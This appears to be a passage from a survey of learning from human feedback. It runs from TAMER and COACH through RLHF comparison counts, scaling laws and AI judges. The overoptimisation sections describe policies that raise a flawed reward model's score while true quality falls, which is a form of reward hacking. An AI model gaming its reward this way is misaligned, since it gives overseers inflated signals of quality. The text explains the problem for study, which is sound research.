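However, TAMER agents often stop improving sooner than agents that learn from the environment's reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as richer in information than the environment's reward but, unlike that reward, flawed. Trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. In tests that included Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, TAMER agents were far ahead early on, but many agents that learned from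 the environment's reward later overtook them.

Knox and Stone therefore tried to combine the two. A person first trains a TAMER agent, and the finished model H then guides an agent that learns from the environment's reward. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) compared four ways to do this, with β again setting the strength of the guidance. Reward shaping adds βH to the reward, and Q augmentation adds βH to the action's estimated value throughout learning. Action biasing adds βH to the estimated value only when the agent chooses an action, while control sharing lets the TAMER model choose the action with probability β.

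Action biasing and control sharing worked best on both Mountain Car and Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They beat both the TAMER agent and the agent without human guidance. Reward shaping made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even at its best setting. The two successful methods use human feedback to decide what the agent tries, but the agent still learns the value of each action from the real reward. A trainer's mistake therefore wastes some attempts but doesn't corrupt the agent's value estimates.

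The guidance also has to fade, or the trainer's flaws would limit the agent permanently. In the 2010 experiments, several methods multiplied its weight by 0.98 after every episode, which halves it in about 34 episodes. The 2011 study also let people give feedback at any time during training. Their influence grew in parts of the task where they had recently given feedback and slowly faded when they stopped.

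### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement of an action doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two episodes, people saw either a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog that took a long way round, or a "good" dog that took the best route. In the third episode every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

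People praised a mediocre step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised the same step otherwise. Their average feedback was 9.8 when the earlier behaviour was bad, −18.3 when it was alright and −10.8 when it was good.

This resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, whose value is written V. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about 5. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage falls from about 10 to about 0 as the agent adopts it, so a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise good behaviour less and less.

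MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the advantage and use it to update the policy. COACH puts the human feedback f in its place and changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely, so praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely and silence changes nothing. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. People's feedback does not match the advantage exactly. When a dog that had been doing alright kept behaving as before, the advantage of its step was about zero, but people gave the step −18.3, perhaps because they expected the dog to have improved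 by then.

A trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so a newcomer might need longer. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons.

The forgetting happens because TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score. Suppose a trainer presses "good" ten times in quick succession when the robot stays still near a ball, and five times when it drives towards a cylinder. TAMER learns scores of about 10 and 5. When both objects are present, the robot correctly stays still and the trainer presses "good" once. TAMER treats that press as a new example with a score of 1, which lowers its estimate for staying still. If the estimate falls below 5, the robot will drive towards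 the cylinder even though it was praised for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a similar situation, and the robot did move after being rewarded for staying. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely, so a trainer can safely give less of it as the robot improves.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treated "right" and "wrong" as evidence from an imperfect witness. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then

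P(action is right) = Cᵈ ÷ (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

| Trainer's reliability C | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The unreliable trainer needs a lead of 14 "right" labels to reach the 0.94 that the reliable one reaches with a lead of two. The unreliable trainer also builds a lead more slowly, because more of the labels cancel out. If the action is right, ten labels give the reliable trainer an average lead of six and the unreliable one an average lead of one. The reliable trainer therefore needs three or four labels to reach 0.94, and the unreliable one needs about 140. With C at 0.5, no number of labels is enough. The minimum amount of feedback depends so heavily on how often the trainer is right that a count of button presses is of little use without an estimate of it.

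Advise multiplies the human evidence for each action by the evidence from the agent's own experience, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and experience gives the first a 30% chance of being best. If a trainer with C = 0.8 labels that action "right" once, the human evidence gives it an 80% chance. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the first action and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the second, so the agent chooses the first with probability 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. As the agent gains experience and becomes more certain, one label changes its behaviour less.

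Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. They simulated the trainer: a person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program then gave labels with a chosen frequency and reliability. The table shows the gain in total reward over 300 episodes as a fraction of the maximum possible, where zero means the agent did no better than one with no feedback.

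| Simulated feedback | Gain in Pac-Man | Gain in Frogger |
|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| After 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| After every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | 0.02 |

With a tenth as much correct feedback, agents still achieved between a quarter and a third of the gain, so extra feedback had diminishing returns but even sparse feedback helped. Constant feedback that was barely more accurate than chance gave no measurable benefit, despite providing ten times as many labels as the sparse feedback.

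The unreliable feedback also did almost no harm to Advise, but it did harm the other methods. In Pac-Man, they scored −0.33 with action biasing, −0.47 with reward shaping and −2.87 with control sharing. These methods have settings for how much weight to give the trainer's feedback, and the researchers had tuned them for perfect feedback. When they varied the setting for action biasing, the best value for this feedback was zero, which means ignoring the trainer completely. But when feedback came after half of the actions and was 80% reliable, action biasing gained 0.25 in Pac-Man, almost twice as much as Advise.

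Advise needs an estimate of C, and a wrong estimate can waste good feedback. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as one with no trainer. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is so rare that few later labels can correct an early mistake.

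### Ten minutes of continuous feedback

Buttons also lose information because a trainer cannot easily use them to show that an action was slightly good. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with an on-screen scale. The trainer rates the agent continuously by moving the mouse along the scale, and the program adds the rating at each step to the environment's reward.

The researchers recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Each gave ten minutes of feedback per task while the agent learned to bowl, find treasure in a maze or catch a hiding opponent. Meanwhile, the program trained a reward model on the person's ratings. The model then replaced the person for another ten minutes of training.

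In the two maze tasks, agents with human feedback had success rates up to 30% higher than those without it, and they reached the unguided agents' level in half the time. Feedback made little difference in bowling, which gives a reward after every roll. Rewards in the maze tasks are sparse, so feedback adds more there. After two minutes of feedback, agents in the treasure task already explored the maze faster than unguided agents, although the unguided ones later caught up in exploration.

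GUIDE adds feedback to the reward, like the reward shaping that performed poorly for Knox and Stone. GUIDE may have worked because its ratings are much denser than occasional button presses. An updated version of TAMER, which learned only from the feedback, did worse than GUIDE in the mazes. The researchers also trained agents on an expert-written reward for exploring and approaching the target, and treated those agents' performance as an upper limit for GUIDE. Ten minutes of feedback may be unnecessary when a designer can write such a reward.

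The 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the average participant did. Scores on the tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together best predicted how well people's agents performed.

The learned substitute for human feedback is the least tested part of GUIDE. Its predictions looked sensible on attempts it had not been trained on, but the researchers did not compare it with ten more minutes of human feedback, or with continuing on the environment's reward alone. The agents kept improving after the people stopped giving feedback, but agents that had never had a trainer also kept improving over that period.

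### Spending a fixed number of hints

A hint about which action to take can give an agent more information than a judgement of the action it took. If there are eight possible actions, naming the right one gives three bits, while "good" or "bad" gives only one. A teacher with a limited number of hints still has to decide when to use them.

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) compared four teaching strategies in Mountain Car and Pac-Man. The teachers were agents that had already learned the task, not people.

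- **Early advising** uses the hints in the first states the student meets, when it knows least.
- **Importance advising** saves them for states where the choice of action matters.
- **Mistake correcting** gives a hint in an important state only if the student was about to choose a different action from the teacher's.
- **Predictive advising** does the same without being told the student's choice, by predicting it from past behaviour.

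The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If Pac-Man's options are worth 100, 95 and 90 points, the importance of the state, which is the gap between the best and worst options, is 10, and a hint would achieve little. If they are worth 100, 80 and −300 because a ghost is round one corner, the importance is 400. In a typical game of Pac-Man, most states had low importance and a few had very high importance, so giving every hint at the start would waste many of them.

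Torrey and Taylor found that the same number of hints had different effects on learning depending on when the teacher gave them. Giving hints only to correct mistakes wastes the fewest, but the student has to announce each action before taking it. The teacher can predict the action instead, but this is hard to do well. In Mountain Car, the predictions were right only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three actions.

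The student's initial value estimates also affect how quickly it benefits from advice. If they are too high, untried actions look better than the one it was just advised to take, so it tries those before repeating the advised action. Torrey and Taylor used low initial estimates so that an advised action would look better than the untried ones as soon as it succeeded. With high estimates, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the advice budget was too small.

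The teacher with the highest average score may not give the best advice. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that how much a teacher's scores varied relative to their average was an important guide to the quality of its advice.

People have trouble giving hints to an agent that acts many times a second. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa addressed this in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* with an interface that let the teacher freeze a game of Frogger, rewind it by up to 50 states, and play from there before handing back control. This resembles the takeovers used with robots, except that the teacher can undo the mistake first. The teachers were 49 college students, who could each spend up to ten minutes and advise up to 5,000 actions. After each session, the researchers made 30 copies of the agent and let them continue without help.

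They compared these agents with others that had computer teachers, using the best policy from an unaided run as the teacher.

| Teacher | Limit on advised actions | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.38 |
| Person with Time Warp | 5,000 | 40.96 |
| Program, when the student asks in an important state | 5,000 | 41.78 |
| Program, after mistakes in important states | 3,000 | 42.46 |
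| Program, in important states | 5,000 | 44.80 |

Mistake correcting achieved 87% of the gain from importance advising with a 40% smaller advice budget. The human teachers did almost as well as the programs, even though they gave nearly all of their help in the first 100 of about 5,000 episodes. A teaching program has to stay throughout training and needs a policy that already works, so it is a poor substitute for a person on a task nobody has solved yet.

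Immediately after the human sessions, the agents averaged only 11.70, less than half of what unaided agents eventually reached. The ten minutes of help therefore gave the agents a better starting point for later practice rather than directly making them good players. Scores at this stage were also a poor guide to the final result. Agents that were above average when their teacher left finished with 39.27, while those below average finished with 42.22. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the gain from having any teacher. Burn and colleagues suggest that the seemingly worse teachers had shown their agents more of the game.

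### Asking for help when progress stops

The agent can also decide when to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a rule called SPARQ, under which the agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. The agent must wait after each request before asking again, and it stops asking when the request budget runs out. The helper supplies the next action, and each request slightly reduces the agent's reward.

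In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube, and a program acted as the helper. Each agent trained for 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks for help | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls or reverses (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Constantly | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ achieved perfect success with half as much help as constant asking. But its timing did not produce the reduction, since random requests achieved the same success with slightly less help. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. They argue that SPARQ learned more steadily and spread its requests more evenly, which could be easier on a human helper. They have yet to test it on a real robot or across several random starting points. SPARQ should have a bigger advantage over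 random requests in a game like Pac-Man, where a few states matter far more than the rest.

### How people's feedback changes

The simulated trainer in *Policy Shaping* gave labels at the same rate throughout training. Real trainers usually give less feedback as training goes on. Like a falling intervention rate, this decline could mean that the agent has improved or that the person is tired. The dog experiment supports the first explanation, because fatigue would not make people praise a step after bad behaviour and criticise the same step after good behaviour. But it measured whether feedback was positive or negative, not how often people gave it, so fatigue may still explain part of the decline. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by secretly returning a trained agent to an earlier, worse policy. If the trainer had been giving less feedback because the agent was doing well,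 the feedback should resume.

A decline in feedback does the most harm when an algorithm treats feedback as part of the reward. When praise for a good action stops, the action's estimated value falls and the agent may gradually stop choosing it. Keeping its behaviour steady would take constant praise, which no trainer can keep up for long. With COACH or Advise, the agent keeps what it learned from earlier feedback when the trainer stops responding.

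The kind of input affects how much people give and how accurate it is. Bignold and colleagues had ten people judge an agent's actions in Mountain Car and ten others suggest actions to it. None had experience of machine learning, and each could stop whenever they liked. Those who suggested actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps. They also responded to almost twice the share of steps, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Suggestions were also right about twice as often as judgements, which was a much clearer difference.

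Bignold and colleagues think that reaction time explains much of this. A person had half a second to respond before the agent took its next step. "Go right" is usually still good advice one step later, because the car needs to keep accelerating in the same direction for a while. But an untrained agent keeps switching actions, so a late "bad" can be applied to a different action, perhaps a good one, even though the trainer judged the earlier action correctly.

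Designers try to correct for this by matching each piece of feedback to an earlier action, but the right delay varies. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds for their robot, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers. GUIDE used one second in the mazes and two in bowling. A poorly chosen delay lowers C in the policy-shaping formula, as a careless trainer does, so a better delay can reduce the number of labels an agent needs without extra human effort.

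People give worse feedback when an agent keeps asking them questions. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which the agent's constant questions bored and frustrated people. Some admitted that they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching.

### Who starts the feedback

A system can ask for feedback on a schedule or wait for people to offer it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted objects into crates while a humanoid robot carried the crates around them and past two other robots. After every third delivery, 21 participants saw a question asking whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. Another 23 could open the same question whenever they wanted.

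| | System asks | Person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Positive responses | 93% | 78% |

The people who chose when to respond gave fewer answers, but their answers matched much more closely how safe they said they had felt. There was also weak evidence that their answers were more sensitive to the robot coming close to them. The two groups reported similar mental effort and spent about as long on each answer, so the other group's extra answers added little burden, but they were less informative. A robot trained on them might learn that its behaviour was almost always fine.

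Coroiu and colleagues did not train a robot on either set of answers, so the experiment does not show which set would produce a safer robot. They also excluded four people who gave no feedback, although a system that depends on people to speak up risks getting none. In their review of 20 earlier studies, the most common measure of feedback was the number of responses, and the scheduled questions did better on that measure.

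The schedule may have encouraged positive answers, because each question appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which could be several seconds after it had passed too close to someone. The wording may also have contributed, since a safety stop prevented every collision and people could reasonably answer that the distance had been sufficient. Prompting people just after a close pass might produce more useful answers without relying on them to initiate feedback.

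## Comparisons and reward models: how many human judgements are enough

A trainer who presses "good" has to decide what counts as good, and that standard shifts as the agent improves. Comparisons avoid this problem and are often easier to make. Most people can see which of two robots walks better, even if they would struggle to score either walk out of ten.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train a reward model, then used that model to train the agent. Developers later applied this approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models.

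### Turning comparisons into a reward

The method trains a policy and a reward model side by side:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers, so that the clips people preferred get higher total rewards.
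4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output, and the cycle returns to the first step.

The third step needs a link between rewards and choices. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, provides one:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the reward model's total for clip A. If the totals for A and B are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training shifts the two totals to reduce this loss. Only the difference between them matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which stops one mistake on an obvious pair from distorting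 the model.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human comparisons beat those trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human labels came from a single run. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons they made in less than an hour.

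### How a few judgements steer millions of steps

The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps. By this measure, the density of human involvement was at most 0.55%. But the reward model graded all 50 million steps, so every update to the policy depended on people's preferences.

This can work because recognising good behaviour is often much simpler than producing it. People comparing clips of the one-legged robot had instructions to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. A network can learn a rule like that from a few hundred examples. The policy still needs a lot of practice to learn which joint movements carry the robot to the right, but practice is cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, while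 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage cost about $36.

### A threshold at about 2,000 comparisons

Recognising a good answer to any question a user might ask is harder than recognising movement to the right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how many comparisons a reward model needs for this harder task. They replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and always labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. This method produced 90,000 comparisons for training, and the gold model's scores served as an exact measure of "true" quality. The researchers then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of this data.

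With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other results and may be specific to their set-up.

A small set of comparisons also means few training updates, so the models might just have needed more training. To check, the researchers trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times and compared the result with training once on 8,000. A model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The last column shows how often a model with each loss would be right if its confidence were the same for every pair and matched its accuracy.

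| Training data | Loss on new comparisons | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 64% |

Repeating the same comparisons did not change the quality of the responses the reward models selected, but adding new comparisons improved it substantially. As with demonstrations, reusing human data did not replace collecting more.

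This is much better evidence for a minimum than the RLGame tournament, which tested only two amounts of human play. The number needed depends on how complicated the preferences are, so 2,000 is not a general minimum for learning from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' robots needed only 700.

### Overoptimisation

Training pushes the policy to maximise the modelled reward, even where the reward model is wrong. At first, modelled reward and true quality rise together. Later, the policy produces responses that the reward model overrates, and true quality falls while modelled reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation.

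Gao and colleagues measured it for reinforcement learning and for a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They tracked the distance d between the optimised policy and the starting policy, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the reward model's errors catch up. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.9 when d is 3 and is back to zero when d is 6. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Training the reward model on more comparisons raised true quality and reduced overoptimisation.

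One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model scored "A sponge" highest out of ten responses, and a description of a tornado highest out of 100. Its score for the top response rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. But the pattern is clear only on average. Out of 30,000 responses to the same riddle, the reward model's top-scoring answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

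Random error in the reward model cannot by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose modelled reward is true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then half of any gain in modelled reward is real, so true quality rises more slowly than modelled reward but never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy produces answers less like those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

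A designer can limit the damage by stopping early or by adding a KL penalty, which had much the same effect in these experiments. The right time to stop depends on how good the reward model is, and therefore on how many comparisons it was trained on.

### A scaling law for comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They proved that, in a simplified model of the problem,

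Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- Δ is the policy's gain in average true reward over the starting policy.
- σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses.
- K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from the starting policy.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. The simplified model assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from the same bell curve, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare does not know the rewards or future prompts.

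The first half of the proof concerns K. The starting policy chooses without regard to true reward, so its average choice is an average response. To do better, a policy has to move probability towards responses in the upper tail of the bell curve. The better these responses are, the rarer they are, and the more KL divergence it takes to favour them. A standard inequality expresses this trade-off for any positive number t:

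Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

As t grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. Their sum is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore requires at least four times the KL budget.

The second limit depends on M. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The policy has no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Only about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the current prompt, and even if the comparisons revealed the best of these, the policy could do no better than choose it. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, because each new draw is less likely than the last to set a record. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead. Both limits always apply, so the bound is the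 smaller of the two.

The table shows the bound when p is 0.1 and the KL budget is too large to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | Highest possible gain | Added by the last tenfold increase | KL budget needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.73σ | – | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.46σ | 0.74σ | 6.0 |
| 20,000 | 4.07σ | 0.61σ | 8.3 |
| 200,000 | 4.60σ | 0.53σ | 10.6 |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises the bound from 3.46σ to 4.07σ, or by about 18%. If the KL budget K were only 4, the bound would be 2.83σ in both cases. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the budget in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

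They also showed that the gain from one policy is within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound when M and K are large. Under this policy, the designer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, so 2,000 comparisons are enough to rank 63 responses completely.

To test the law on real networks, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true quality each achieved. The labels again came from a large model instead of people, this time a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest reward models, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in quality, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two was right. The √(log M) curve fit the larger reward models better. Under both curves, the benefit of additional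 comparisons diminishes steeply.

### How the law and the threshold fit together

According to the law, the first comparisons can be the most valuable. In the table, 200 comparisons allow more than half the gain that 200,000 allow. Gao and colleagues, however, found that the first 2,000 gave almost no benefit. The two results can both hold because the law sets an upper limit on what any method could learn from the comparisons, and a particular network may learn less. The theory's guaranteed gains are for an ideal reward model that makes perfect use of every answer, but a real one first has to learn which features of a response matter.

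The experiments are a weak test of the threshold, although they start below it. The ten models behind each curve were evenly spaced in √(log M), so only two or three of them had about 2,000 comparisons or fewer. Aouad and colleagues also trained in batches of 600, so the smallest model made a single update, with comparisons from just two prompts. Its performance reflects a lack of training as well as a lack of data, and no run repeated the data to separate the two. The fitted curve also has a free constant, a, so it can start at any height, including close to zero at 600 comparisons. The good fit supports steeply diminishing returns across the whole range, but it provides little evidence about the first few hundred comparisons.

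The threshold could also be partly due to how Gao and colleagues measured learning. In their results, improving from guessing to an equivalent accuracy of 56% lowers the loss by only 0.007, while improving from 56% to 64% lowers it by another 0.031. Steady progress in accuracy would therefore look like a slow start followed by a sudden improvement in the loss. But they saw a similar threshold in the quality of the selected responses, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

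The two studies also used different networks. Aouad and colleagues started from newer language models, which may need fewer comparisons to recognise a good answer. An experimenter could settle the question by training current reward models on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons, repeating each set until the model stops improving.

Neither study shows how many *human* judgements are enough. People disagree with one another and make mistakes, so they may have to give more labels than a consistent model. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and the same curve still fitted well. But their noise was random, whereas people can share a mistaken preference.

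### Collecting comparisons during training

A reward model can only learn from the behaviour people have seen. Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, keeping the number of labels about the same, and got poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so they showed little of the play the reward model would need to evaluate in a better agent.

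*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of collecting comparisons for a language model with 9 billion parameters. The offline version collected every comparison from the starting policy. The periodic version retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, and the online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The fourth version was also online but chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses, and 100 small networks predicted the outcome of every pair. It then collected a comparison of the pair on which their predictions varied most.

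The fourth version, with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched the offline version with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond the data. A reward model trained on human feedback both simulated the people and evaluated the final responses, so a policy that learned its quirks would score well.

When returns diminish this steeply, even a small gain in quality takes a huge number of extra comparisons, so a slightly better method can produce a tenfold saving in labels. In the worked example above, a method that got 18% more out of 2,000 comparisons would match the bound for 20,000.

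Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response it has just tried. Without that change, online collection would have looked much less valuable.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

It is less clear whether choosing the pairs carefully is worth the effort. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and found that on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

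*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Active and random selection both used pairs collected from the current policy and the same number of labels. Active selection gave no consistent advantage, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model that was prone to collapse. When that model was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered its scores on general ability tests by about 10 points on average, with huge variation between runs, while active selection barely lowered them.

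Random pairs from the current policy may already be informative enough. If so, most of the benefit comes from collecting comparisons during training. Asghari and colleagues found that selecting pairs added a large further benefit, but they used a different selection rule, a larger model and a separate reward model. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, using the same prompts and one labelled pair per prompt. The table shows how much the benchmark scores of a language model and a reward model each improved after training on the resulting data.

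| How the program chose pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that both look strong | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality trained a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on a full set collected without active selection. For the language model, choosing pairs with the most uncertain outcome or pairs of two strong responses worked worse than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong responses differ too little in quality to teach the model much.

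*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), by contrast, argues for asking about near-ties, because the most ambiguous pairs give the most informative answers. The Bradley-Terry formula illustrates the trade-off. If two responses differ by 3 in reward, people prefer the better one 95% of the time, so the answer is reliable but mostly predictable. If they differ by 0.2, people prefer the better one only 55% of the time. That answer is hard to predict, so it helps to pin down the exact difference in reward, but it is an unreliable guide to which response a policy should copy. Near-ties therefore suit a designer who wants precise rewards, while large gaps suit one who wants to train a policy directly on the pairs.

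The number of pairs can also understate the effort needed to collect them. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs, each containing the best of 16 responses, was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs that each came from only two responses. The smaller set still requires somebody to find the best of the 16 responses for each pair. Recording how strongly people prefer a response is another way to get more from each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a sign of strength and matched standard training on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs.

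### Replacing people with AI judges

Most of these recent studies used AI labels, largely because they cost less. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, one human comparison costs about $1 or more, and an AI comparison less than $0.01. Its rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the bias in AI labels as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring a response and people's.

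More labels reduce noise but not bias. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, and that out of 1,000 labels each, people choose it 600 times and an AI judge biased towards long answers chooses it 100 times. Most of the human labels are then right and most of the AI labels are wrong, so training the reward model on another million AI labels would only reinforce the error.

How often AI judges agree with people depends on what the judges are asked. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested a 405-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses that people had already labelled. When the model compared the two responses directly, it agreed with people on 73% of summary pairs, 68% of helpfulness pairs and 60% of harmlessness pairs. When it scored each response separately, agreement rose to 79%, 74% and 82%.

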